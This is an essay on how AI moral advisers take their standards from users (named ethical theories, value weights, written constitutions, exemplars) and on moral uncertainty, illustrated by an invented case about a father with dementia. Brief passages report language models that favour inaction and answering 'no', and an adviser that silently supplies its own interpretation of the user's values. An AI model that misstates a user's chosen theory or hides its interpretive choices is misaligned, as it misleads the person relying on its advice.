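# What users choose in an AI moral adviser: theories, value weights, constitutions or people to emulate

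## What a user sets in an AI moral adviser

An AI moral adviser is a system that tells a user what she ought to do, or helps her work it out, by standards she has at least partly supplied. Philosophers have been proposing such systems since about 2015, under names such as "moral AI", "artificial moral advisor" and "artificial ethics assistant". Their standard examples are modest ones, such as a woman who cares about the environment and has an empty cup to throw away. She does not know whether the cup is recyclable, or whether anyone recycles what goes into the nearest bin, and she will not spend twenty minutes finding out. She throws it in, and may well fall short of her own standard.

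Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, treat the cup example as typical of how people go wrong. People miss or ignore relevant information. They make judgments that contradict principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of a committed egalitarian. Sometimes they judge well but don't act on their judgment. Software that had the user's standards could gather the facts, go through the options and report which one meets those standards best, leaving the decision to the user.

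Most of the difficulty lies in getting the standards into the software. The user might name an ethical theory, a general account of what makes acts right, such as utilitarianism (the right act is the one that does the most good overall) or Kantian ethics (some duties hold whatever the consequences). She might set value weights, numbers that fix how much each value counts against the others. She might also adopt a constitution, which is a written set of principles, or name a person whose judgment she trusts. The unit of choice is the kind of thing she selects to set the adviser's standards.

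### Why the standards come from the user

Designers could build the right moral standards into an adviser themselves if they could agree on what those standards are. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) answer an objection to moral enhancement, the project of making people morally better by technical means, usually drugs or other biomedical interventions. The objection is that people cannot agree on a single account of right action, so the project has no agreed target and must fail. Savulescu and Maslen reply that this is at most a problem for some biomedical interventions. A drug that dampens aggression pushes everyone who takes it in the same direction, whereas an adviser tailored to its user can serve people who disagree with one another and so preserves the plurality of moral values.

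They also appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to govern herself by values she endorses. Haste, fatigue and bias keep people from acting on their values, and an adviser that corrects for these makes its user more autonomous. This second reason would hold even if philosophers established which moral theory is correct, because a user might still have no reason of her own to follow advice based on that theory.

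Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, thinks this leaves too much to the user. His example is John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abuse a Chinese person and does not report it, because of a bias he picked up in childhood. If John used the 2015 adviser, he would give justice and benevolence the maximum weight because he believes he cares about both, and the adviser would recommend reporting the officer. John would ignore the advice because, in his eyes, Chinese people do not count in such situations. Klincewicz concludes that people with such an adviser will keep acting as they did before, and he would prefer a system that argues with them from Kantian or utilitarian premises.

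John's case is weaker evidence against user-set values than it seems, because the adviser gives him good advice based on values he chose. The failure comes afterwards, at a point where a Kantian argument might fail too. Klincewicz's objection is stronger for users whose chosen values are themselves bad. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, later distinguished bringing a user's judgments into line with her own core values from making those judgments morally better, two jobs that the earlier debate had not separated. An adviser with user-set standards may be able to do the first for anybody, but it does the second only for users whose values were roughly sound to begin with, even if designers limit the values they permit.

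### From a weighted list to an ideal observer

In the passage that Klincewicz quotes from the chapter, the user of the 2015 adviser picks the values and principles he holds from a long list and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The suggested list has nine entries: the autonomy of others, helping others, not harming them, justice or fairness, legality, environmental protection, family and other significant relationships, keeping commitments and promises, and maximising net utility, which means making sure that overall benefits outweigh overall costs. The system estimates how far each course of action would uphold or compromise each value, adjusts for the weights and suggests the best option. It is odd to list maximising net utility as one value among nine, since it is very nearly the whole of utilitarianism.

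In addition to this core, one component monitors conditions that affect judgment, such as lack of sleep, and another takes the user through questions, such as whether the act would cross a line he had promised not to cross. The system also learns from the user's conduct. If he acts in a way that puts legality before fairness, it shifts the weights to match. This is odd in a device meant to help people whose conduct falls short of their values, because every lapse slightly changes the standard the device applies.

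Two years later Giubilini and Savulescu linked the adviser to an older philosophical idea, the ideal observer. The American philosopher Roderick Firth had proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. His observer knows all non-ethical facts and is "omnipercipient", able to imagine and use all of those facts at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. Firth wrote that any plausible description of such an observer "will be a partial description of God", a line Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*. Critics had complained that no human being fits the description, but Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that software might come closer.

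The adviser comes closer to the observer on some traits than on others. Software has no emotions to distort its calculations, and Giubilini and Savulescu expect the same criteria and the same facts to yield the same advice. But the adviser cannot be omniscient, as Firth's observer is. Firth could not limit his observer to the morally relevant facts, because a test of moral relevance would have presupposed an answer to the question he was trying to settle, what morality is. A working program cannot gather every fact, so it needs such a test, and Giubilini and Savulescu take it from the user. For example, a user who cares about animals gets facts about farming methods. The adviser is disinterested, like the observer, unless the user instructs it to favour someone, as a daughter might well do for her father.

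An adviser that relies on the user's own principles is no longer what Firth called absolute, meaning free of any reference to what some particular person likes or believes. When it says "You ought to do this", it means "If these are your principles, you ought to do this." That is a weaker claim than it sounds, because it can be true even when the principles are dreadful, and it leaves open whether anyone should hold them. Giubilini and Savulescu regard ethical relativism as indefensible, but they describe the relativist adviser as a practical first step away from it, because surprising advice can lead users to reconsider their principles. A would-be utilitarian who hears that she should give most of her income to charity may decide to give more than she does now, or may decide that she is not a utilitarian.

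Ben-Moshe objects that Firth's ideal observer is so far removed from human beings that it is unclear how anyone could know its reactions, or why they should bind anyone. Basing the observer on the user's own principles helps explain why its reactions should bind her. But the problem of knowing those reactions returns in a new form, because she has to trust that the software has correctly worked out what her principles require.

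Giubilini and Savulescu mention in passing several forms in which a user could supply her standards. Experts could prepare ready-made versions of the adviser, such as a utilitarian one, or a Catholic one for people who want to be good Catholics but do not know which principles apply where. A strict utilitarian's adviser would use only expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability and added up), while other people's advisers would weigh expected utility against other criteria, such as religious ones. Fuller versions could suggest what "moral paragons or leaders" had chosen in similar situations. The 2017 proposal thus includes theories, weights and people to emulate, but Giubilini and Savulescu never compare the three. They do give a reason to doubt that theories will suit everyone, which is that most people do not think of themselves as utilitarians or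 Kantians, and some have never met the words. The adviser might therefore have to learn these people's standards by questioning them.

A constitution is a written set of principles that someone tells or trains an AI model to follow. This option came with language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take instructions in ordinary prose. In 2022, OʼNeill and colleagues wrote that no existing system let users personalise recommendations by their moral values in a fine-grained way. A user can now write a page of principles and ask a chatbot for advice based on them, though the advice may not follow them.

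All of these forms require the user to settle her standards before asking her question. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue from research on moral judgment that people instead construct their values as situations require, and they consider this flexibility a useful feature of human thinking. They find the weighted list of 2015 somewhat more realistic than the adviser of 2017, since it at least allows for competing values, but they think both wrongly assume a stable moral framework. The proposers of the earlier designs have largely come to agree. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), a group that includes Savulescu, criticize those designs for relying on static inputs and propose a language model that infers a person's shifting values from her own writings. The user of that system selects evidence about herself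 rather than a standard.

### Ana's decision and the four steps

In an invented case, Ana's father has early dementia and can no longer manage alone. When he was well, she promised him that he would never live in a care home. Ana has three options. She can care for him at home, which keeps her promise but leaves nearly all of the work to her. She can move him into a care home, where there are trained staff at all hours, but that would break her promise. Or he can go to a day centre and spend his nights at home with her. This keeps the promise as she worded it, but he would spend his days among strangers and she would still be on duty at night. He can still say what he wants, but nobody knows how long he will be able to.

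Whatever kind of thing the user selects, the process has four steps: she selects it, the system interprets her selection, applies the result to the facts, and gives advice. Giubilini and Savulescu break down an ordinary restaurant app similarly: it takes in information, models it by the user's criteria, performs its task and returns a result. They do not list interpretation as a separate step. "Close" and "cheap" need little interpretation when the user is choosing a restaurant, but interpretation may be most of what an adviser does when the question is about a promise to a parent.

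Ana chooses for herself, but from a menu someone else wrote. If it lists "promises" and "family" but not what her father would have wanted had he foreseen his illness, she must fit that under one of the existing entries or leave it out. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that no adviser can be fully personal, because other people's values shape its design in ways no user could fully reconstruct.

The system then has to decide what Ana's selection means. Suppose she has ranked promises above everything else. Did she promise that he would never live in a care home, or did she use those words to mean that she would never abandon him? Does a promise still bind once the person who received it has forgotten it? If he now says that he would not mind moving, does that release her? Ana may have firm views on these questions, but the word she picked from the menu does not express them, so the system supplies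 its own answers and may not tell her.

Much of applying the standard is factual. The system has to estimate how quickly the illness will progress, how Ana will cope with broken nights and how her father would settle among strangers. Software may be better than Ana at some of these forecasts. But the system also has to choose which facts to look for and how to describe the options. Liu and colleagues point out that people can represent the same event in several ways, each emphasizing different features, and that there is no objective standard for ranking them. "Putting him in a care home" and "getting him round-the-clock nursing" can describe the same act, but they influence the decision in different directions.

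In the last step, the system puts its result into words. It can name a single option or, as Giubilini and Savulescu suggest, rank all of them by how closely they comply with the user's standards. The order in which it presents the options can itself affect how people reason, as O'Neill and colleagues note. The system also determines how much of its reasoning Ana sees. If she agrees to the day centre only because the system recommends it, she has no grounds of her own for the decision. O'Neill and colleagues cite a philosophical view that acting morally requires understanding the reasons that bear on the act. On that view, even a good choice by Ana would fall short. She would also be no better prepared to decide when her father gets worse and the question comes up again.

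Theories, weights, constitutions and people to emulate divide these judgments between user and system in different ways. They differ in what must be true of morality for the choice to make sense. If Ana uses numbers to weigh her promise against her own health, she assumes that the two share a scale. If she picks a theory, she assumes that her moral view is, or should be, a theory that she applies to cases. They also differ in how much the system has to fill in. The name of a theory is a word or two and a constitution may run to pages, but neither is likely to mention details such as day centres. A third difference is fidelity, which is how closely the advice follows the user's selection. Ana could get some idea of it by checking whether the advice changes when she changes her selection and stays the same when she only rewords her question. Finally, they differ in how finely they record a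 view. Ana might hold that a promise to her father binds her more than a promise to a colleague would, but binds her less once keeping it starts to harm him. She could state this in one sentence as a written principle, but could not express it with a single weight on "promises".

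## Choosing a named ethical theory

Choosing a named theory takes a user very little effort. Ana picks "utilitarianism" or "Kantian ethics" from a menu, and the system has to turn that label into advice about a care home. Developers have done this by writing the theory as rules in code, describing it to a language model in a prompt, or training a model on reasoning in the theory's style. In each case, someone other than Ana decides much of what the theory means.

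### Rules in code

The earliest approach was to code ethical theories into programs. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) mentions a program called Jeremy that implements a single theory, hedonistic utilitarianism, the version of utilitarianism in which only pleasure is good in itself. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) present HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that holds several theories at once, so that a robot can tell a person what each one permits.

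A programmer describes the situation to HERA as a model. The model lists the possible actions and their consequences, with equations that determine which consequences follow from which actions. It also records what the agent intends by each action and assigns every action and consequence a whole-number utility. HERA represents an ethical theory as a formula, which it checks against the model. For the utilitarian formula, let U(w) be the sum of the utilities of everything that holds if the agent takes option w. Option w is permissible if and only if U(w) ≥ U(v) for every alternative v.

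One of the test cases resembles Ana's situation. A care robot must get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, and it tells him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. He believes this, exercises and stays healthy. Lindner and colleagues assign his false belief a utility of −1 and his health +5, so lying totals 4, well above honesty, and the utilitarian formula permits it. HERA also includes the principle of double effect, which allows bad side effects but never a bad means to a good end. That principle forbids the lie because the robot uses the false belief as a means to get Mr Smith to exercise.

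HERA always returns the same verdict for the same model, so fidelity in the last step is perfect, but the earlier steps have problems. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the utilitarian formula presupposes a theory of what is good, and the programmer supplies that theory by typing in −1 and +5. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds the concern that a human must build each causal model in advance, and that the system cannot revise it when circumstances change.

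A formula can also differ from the principle it is named after. In another test case, a boat will sink unless the crew throw the heaviest person on board into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this. The person would have drowned anyway, so by the code's definition of a cause, throwing him in does not cause his death. Few defenders of double effect would accept that.

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, later added Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Because code needs exact definitions, they specify that an action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. They offer two definitions of treating someone as a means and let the programmer choose. Under the narrow definition, an action treats someone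 as a means if it affects them through something that helps bring about one of its goals. Under the wide definition, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects them. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

These definitions handle a lying promise well. The code forbids borrowing money with no intention of repaying it, because the borrower's goal harms the lender. It gives a stranger result when Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. The code forbids this, although everyone ends up better off, because Bob uses Alice's happiness without aiming at it. If the programmer adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the same act becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen also admit that their code cannot handle Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents. A user who picked "Kantian ethics" here would get one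 of Kant's formulations of his principle, with the programmer's preferred definition of "means" and no duty to develop one's talents.

### Prompts and training

With a language model, nobody has to build a causal model by hand, because the user can describe her situation in ordinary sentences and a prompt can describe the theory. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested this approach on twelve open models with between 3 and 123 billion parameters. The prompts paired one of eight ethical theories with a list of values from social science, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten universal values. The models chose between two moral judgments and explained their choice. Combining Schwartz's values with care ethics, which prioritizes empathy and duties within relationships, gave some of the largest gains in accuracy.

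Accuracy here means agreement with the answers recorded in four existing datasets. This is a reasonable measure of whether a model reaches conventional judgments, but not of how faithfully it follows a theory. A model given a utilitarian prompt would lose marks for reaching the unpopular conclusions that utilitarianism implies. Chakraborty and colleagues also never used a theory by itself, because they thought theory-only prompts might be too rigid to guide a model.

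A model's biases can also distort how it applies a theory. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that large language models consistently favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". Act utilitarianism judges each act by its results and gives no preference to inaction. A model biased towards inaction would therefore misreport the theory whenever the best option was to act, unless the prompt overrode the bias. A bias towards "no" could also give Ana contradictory advice, because she could ask whether to move her father or whether to keep him at home and get "no" to both.

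An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, tried training instead. They took 680 ambiguous scenarios with two options each and had a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, reason through each under three theories: utilitarianism, deontology (which puts duties and prohibitions first) and virtue ethics (which asks what an act shows about one's character). They kept the 171 scenarios on which the three verdicts did not all match. They then used 119 of these to train a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, for each theory by reinforcement learning, which favours answers that a program scores highly. They tested each copy on 50 other scenarios, using a prompt that mentioned no theory.

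The copy earned 3 points for a verdict that matched the theory, lost 1 for a mismatch and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list of words typical of the theory, up to 2 points in total. It could therefore still earn 1 point for a wrong verdict by using enough of the listed words, but a right verdict earned 3 points without any of them. An and Du set the cap to keep vocabulary from outweighing the verdict, and with these values it does.

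The utilitarian copy's alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586. The scoring converts matches with each theory into three shares that add up to 1, so 0.964 does not mean that 96 per cent of the verdicts were right. These are also the best scores each copy reached at any point in training, on the same 50 scenarios, so they somewhat overstate performance. The deontological copy peaked halfway through training and then got worse. The alignment score counts only verdicts, not wording, so borrowed vocabulary cannot explain the utilitarian copy's improvement; that copy had learned to choose differently in cases it had not seen.

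The model had learned to match Claude Sonnet 4's predictions of what a utilitarian would choose, which may differ from what utilitarians would actually choose. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be fit to fight again, and the dataset's utilitarian verdict is to kill him. Many utilitarians would disagree, arguing that everyone does better when armies obey a rule against killing the wounded. The training data thus reflect one side of a dispute among utilitarians, and a user who picked the utilitarian label would get that side's view without being told about the dispute.

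The dataset also gives a rough idea of how often the choice of theory matters. The three verdicts matched on about three quarters of the 680 scenarios, even though An and Du had picked scenarios on which human annotators disagreed. However, one model wrote all the verdicts, and its own leanings may have made them more alike.

Both experiments used models far weaker than the ones people now ask for advice. A stronger model might follow a description of Kant's ethics more closely, but someone would still have to choose the description.

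### Ana's decision under three labels

Act utilitarianism judges each act by the total well-being it produces, counting everyone equally. Ana's promise has no weight of its own. Breaking it matters if her father remembers it and would feel betrayed, or if she would be miserable, but otherwise it hardly matters. The system predicts how each option will affect the people involved and adds up the results, perhaps using scores like these invented ones.

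| Option | Father's feelings | Ana's feelings | Total | Total if his old wish counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | +4 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| Care home | +2 | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| Day centre, nights at home | +3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

If well-being consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, as hedonists think, the care home scores higher. Other utilitarians think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants, whether or not he notices. Suppose the system takes their view and deducts 3 points from the care home's score because it frustrates a wish he held for years. If the other scores stay the same, the day centre now scores higher, even though Ana picked "utilitarianism" both times.

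The table also counts only two people. A strict act utilitarian would ask what else Ana could do with her time, and whether the money spent on the care home would do more good if she gave it to strangers. The system has to limit which effects it counts, and the theory's label doesn't specify that limit.

Rule utilitarianism asks which rules would do the most good if people generally accepted them, and judges acts by those rules. This gives the promise some force again, since old people are better off if they can rely on their children's word. The answer for Ana depends on which rule applies. "Keep your promises to your parents" rules out the care home, while "Keep them unless doing so would ruin your health" may allow it within a year. If the rule also makes an exception for promises nobody would have made had they foreseen the illness, Ana may already be free to choose the care home.

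Each exception to a rule looks like an improvement. Critics have argued since the 1960s that a rule that included every such improvement would require exactly what act utilitarianism requires. Rule utilitarians reply that people cannot learn such complicated rules or trust one another to apply them. That seems partly right, but the system still has to guess how complicated the rules can be.

Even under Kantian ethics, which is supposed to be the theory that takes promises most seriously, the verdict on Ana depends on how her maxim, the principle behind her act, is stated. Kant's best-known test is whether one could will that everyone act on one's maxim. If Ana's is "I will break a promise when keeping it becomes a burden", she fails, because nobody would believe promises if everyone acted that way. But suppose it is "I will depart from a promise when an illness neither of us foresaw means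 that keeping it would harm the person I made it to". Everyone could act on that, and people would still have reason to make promises and believe them. Ana could have either maxim in making the same move to the care home. She meant to keep her promise, so the matter isn't settled by Kant's own example, which concerns a man who never intends to keep his word.

Lindner and Bentzen's coded version gives definite answers in Ana's case, but changing one line of the model can change the answer. If the programmer records that the move upsets her father and lists his safety as Ana's goal, the code permits the care home under the narrow definition of "means", because he benefits from the goal. If the programmer lists Ana's rest as the only goal, the code forbids the move. Under the wide definition, it forbids even a move made purely for his safety, because Ana will sleep better as a direct consequence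 and her sleep is not among her goals. The code can also forbid looking after him at home. If the work wears Ana out and she does it only for his benefit, she is using herself merely as a means. The promise affects none of these verdicts unless the programmer adds it to the model.

A careful adviser could ask Ana what she thinks well-being is, how many exceptions her rules allow and what exactly she promised, instead of answering these questions for her. But if she has answers, they shape the advice far more than the name of a theory does.

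### Theory-centrism and the replies to it

Offering users more theories might fix the problems described so far. But critics of theory-centrism, the assumption that a moral view is or should be a theory applied to cases, would object to any list of theories, however long.

Few people defend the claim that users actually hold a named ethical theory. Giubilini and Savulescu grant that most people hold no explicit theory. Evidence also suggests that the theories combine commitments that ordinary people hold separately. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, point out that utilitarianism departs from common sense in two ways. It permits harming an innocent person when this does more good overall, and it requires people to give strangers' interests the same weight as their family's. Philosophers who accept one of these tend to accept the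 other, but among ordinary people the two are only weakly correlated. A user who picks "utilitarianism" because she believes in giving generously to strangers may therefore get an adviser that is much more willing to sacrifice people than she is.

The theories usually offered are also a narrow selection. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that Western ethical values dominate the design of artificial moral agents, at the expense of other theories. If Ana grew up with Confucian ideas about what children owe their parents, her view of the promise would be quite definite, but "utilitarian", "deontological" and "virtue" would all be poor names for it.

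Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies that moral judgment needs general principles. He argues that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it to you, but not if I find out that you stole it from the library. Ana's promise might work the same way, binding her while her father dreads care homes but losing all its force if he tells her, clearly and after thinking about it, that he would like to move into one.

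Dancy's observation counts against any list of duties that always favor or always oppose an act. It is a weaker objection to utilitarianism, a general principle that already implies that a promise matters in some cases and not in others. To rule out every theory, a particularist has to show that no principle of manageable length could capture how reasons change from case to case. That is much harder to show with examples, because a defender of principles can always try adding another condition.

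Bernard Williams had a different complaint. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that theories try to reduce our many ethical ideas, such as loyalty, gratitude and cruelty, to a few very general ones, when we already have too few. He had earlier written that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning has "one thought too many" if he saves his wife both because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations. If Ana keeps her promise because the best set of rules includes one about promises to parents, she may do the right thing, but her father is no longer one of her reasons. This matters more for an adviser than for an ordinary decision procedure, because users are likely to repeat the adviser's reasons to themselves and to the people affected.

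A defender of theories can reply that a stated theory makes advice predictable and open to criticism. If Ana's brother knows which theory the adviser follows, he can work out what it will recommend and say which premise he rejects. If the adviser relies on trained judgment without principles, he can dispute only its verdict.

The reply is good, but a theory's name alone does not support it. He needs the full specification, including what well-being is and whose interests count.

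An explicit theory also gives the user something to revise. Giubilini and Savulescu have in mind reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. A utilitarian who finds the advice too demanding might move to what they call "easy rescue" utilitarianism, which requires doing the most good only when the personal sacrifice is not too great. The user's standard may therefore end up being an amended theory that was not among the original options.

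Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that experts could build the version of a theory that the user's adviser follows. Their Catholic example is a favourable one, because the Catholic Church has an authority that rules on doctrine. Utilitarians have no such authority, so an expert who builds the utilitarian version has to take sides in disputes about well-being and rules, and the user gets that expert's utilitarianism. They would also have experts install basic filters that stop the adviser from recommending, for example, killing or stealing, though they accept that such advice would be right in rare cases. The filters are sensible, but a utilitarian adviser with these filters will sometimes withhold what utilitarianism implies, and its developers ought to tell users so.

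The most persuasive reply is to use a theory as one way of looking at a case, without claiming that it is anyone's whole moral view. Ana does not have to be a utilitarian to learn from a utilitarian analysis, which will make her take her own broken nights seriously. A Kantian analysis might make her ask whether she talks about her father's safety because she is tired. Lindner and colleagues say that some people who discussed dilemmas with their robot became more aware of their own moral standpoints, and HERA suits this use well because it can run several theories on one case. Dancy and Williams could accept most of this. But when the analyses support different choices, Ana needs something other than a theory to decide between them, either her own judgment or, on another proposal, a division of her confidence among the theories.

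### Trust in utilitarian advice

A user who is happy with her choice of theory still has to trust the adviser that applies it. Myers and Everett studied trust in human and artificial moral advisers in four experiments with 2,604 participants. The first had 1,008 participants in the United Kingdom, after exclusions. Each read two dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In some dilemmas the killing was the means of saving the others, as when people hiding from soldiers must smother a crying baby. In others it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. An adviser then either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Half the participants read that their advisers were human, and half read that they were AI systems.

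Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice, and were more willing to blame someone who followed it. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones when the killing was a means of saving others, whether the adviser was human or AI, but more when it was a side effect. Much of this reflected whether participants agreed with the advice, since 70 per cent of their own judgments favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42 per cent in the others. After controlling for agreement, Myers and Everett found that participants trusted the non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of dilemma.

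Agreement had a much larger effect than the type of advice. The F statistic, which measures how much a factor explains relative to chance variation, was 208 for agreement and 23 for type of advice in the side-effect dilemmas, and 321 and 38 in the others. The participants had not chosen the advisers' principles, however. A convinced utilitarian who chose a utilitarian adviser would presumably agree with it most of the time, and so might trust it well enough.

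A more worrying result for user-set advisers is that participants who agreed with an AI adviser's recommendation still expected to agree with it less often in future than with a human adviser. A user who knows her theory well has more reason to expect consistent advice, but the people who need an expert-built version don't know the theory well. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, similarly found that participants often refused to credit a robot's moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own thinking, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

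It is less clear that people want an adviser who sticks to rules. Myers and Everett describe an earlier finding by Everett and colleagues that people trusted someone who respected others' wishes, even when this meant breaking a moral norm, more than a "Kantian" who followed rules whatever the harm. If that carries over to advisers, Ana might trust one that asked what her father wants now more than one that held her to the wording of her promise. A later paper on human decision-makers, *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, disputes how general the preference for non-utilitarians is. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which, when the stakes were high, participants credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency, particularly when it gave a utilitarian recommendation.

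Distrust of AI advice may also depend on how much reasoning comes with it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist on dilemmas from the column. Their 187 participants, who included a panel of scholars and clergy, rated the two about equally useful, and 57 per cent preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. The advisers in Myers and Everett's first experiment stated a principle about a killing in a single sentence. Answers to a newspaper's readers can discuss the case in more detail, which may lead people to trust them.

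Distrust doesn't protect people from influence either. Myers and Everett cite an experiment by Krügel and colleagues on a dilemma in which pushing one man off a footbridge would save several others. The advice participants read shifted their views of the push, and it did so equally whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. If Ana picked a theory without much thought, its verdict could still change her view, even if she told a researcher that she didn't trust the adviser.

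## Dividing confidence among several theories

Ana may be unable to settle on one theory. Sometimes she thinks that only well-being matters, and sometimes that a promise to a parent decides the question. Some designs let her give each theory a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how confident she is that the theory is correct. The credences add up to 1. She might give 0.6 to utilitarianism and 0.4 to a duty-based theory that takes promises very seriously.

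MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) is about decisions of this kind. In their sense, a person can be morally uncertain even when she knows all the facts. Ana could know exactly how her father would fare in each place and still not know what she owes him. They assume that each theory rates the options by choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The adviser then needs a rule that turns credences and ratings into a recommendation.

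Someone also has to set the credences. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which concerns software agents that learn by trial and error, lets the designer set them or take them from a survey of the people affected. When users choose an adviser's standards, a user such as Ana sets the credences herself. That may be harder than picking a theory, since she has to know what each theory claims and put a number on her confidence in it.

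### Following the favourite theory

The simplest rule is to find the theory with the highest credence and do what it recommends. For Ana that is utilitarianism, and the other 40 per cent of her credence has no effect. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that this rule gives consistent choices over time and doesn't require comparing one theory's scores with another's. It also argues that the rule's main rivals either need such comparisons or allow a moral version of a money pump, a series of choices that each look right but together leave a person worse off by her own standards.

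But the advice depends on how finely the menu divides the theories. Suppose the adviser asks Ana which utilitarianism she means, and she splits her 60 per cent equally between the pleasure-based and desire-based versions. Each now has 30 per cent, so the duty theory, at 40 per cent, has the largest share. The adviser therefore switches from recommending the care home to recommending care at home, even if both versions of utilitarianism favour the care home and Ana is as confident as before that one of them is right.

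Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two theories count as one if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes the problem worse, because hardly any two theories meet that condition. They imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 slightly different theories that give extra weight to the worst off. All 98 forbid an option that utilitarianism permits, yet under the rule she should take it because utilitarianism is the single theory in which she has the most credence.

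Choosing the option that is most likely to be permissible would solve Tracy's problem and restore the care home for Ana, but it still ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice among three options. The first is harmless if chimpanzees' welfare has no moral value and extremely wrong if it does, the second is the reverse, and the third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems sensible for someone who is evenly divided, but neither rule could recommend it because no theory ranks it first.

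### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to weigh stakes as well as credences. Their default rule multiplies each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. If C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory Tᵢ and CWᵢ(a) is that theory's score for option a, the expected choiceworthiness of a is

EC(a) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a).

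Decision theorists already handle uncertainty about facts this way, and MacAskill and colleagues see no reason to handle moral uncertainty differently. Someone unsure whether chickens are persons may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can feel or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

With invented scores for two of Ana's options, the calculation looks like this.

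| Option | Utilitarianism (60%) | Duty theory (40%) | Expected score | Expected score with the duty scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 40 | 100 | 64 | 44 |
| Care home | 60 | 50 | 56 | 46 |

Home wins by 64 to 56, although Ana leans towards utilitarianism, which favours the care home. She gives the duty theory less credence, but it favours home by 50 points, while utilitarianism favours the care home by 20.

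In the last column the duty theory's scores are halved, from 100 and 50 to 50 and 25. This doesn't change the theory, which still ranks the options in the same order and rates home twice as high. But the care home now wins by 46 to 44, and it also wins under the highest-credence rule. Home wins only if a point on the duty scale is worth more than 0.6 of a utilitarian point. Ana's 60 and 40 therefore don't determine the advice until someone also sets the exchange rate between the theories and chooses the rule that combines them.

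A language model could easily obscure the first of these decisions by producing plausible scores for both theories. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) proposes combining models of different ethical theories by expected choiceworthiness, but acknowledges that such models output the probability that a label applies, which is not a degree of choiceworthiness. A model can give a 95 per cent probability that breaking a promise is wrong without estimating how wrong it is.

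### The exchange rate between theories

The gaps between a theory's scores can be meaningful. If, according to the theory, getting option B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C, then B's score lies halfway between theirs. But such comparisons fix only the relative sizes of the gaps. Multiplying all of the theory's scores by ten, or adding a hundred to each, still represents the same theory. Adding a constant doesn't change which option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, but multiplying can.

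Some pairs of theories seem to share a unit. If two utilitarians differ only over whether animals count, a human life presumably has the same value on both views. Other pairs agree on some comparisons but lack a common unit. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, agree that saving two similar lives is twice as good as saving one. But when MacAskill and colleagues test this as a common unit, the exchange rate depends on whose lives one uses to set it. Their example is a prioritarianism that values a life at the square root of its length. Nine more years for a person of 16 are worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian (√25 − √16). For a person of 64, they are worth 9 and about 0.5.

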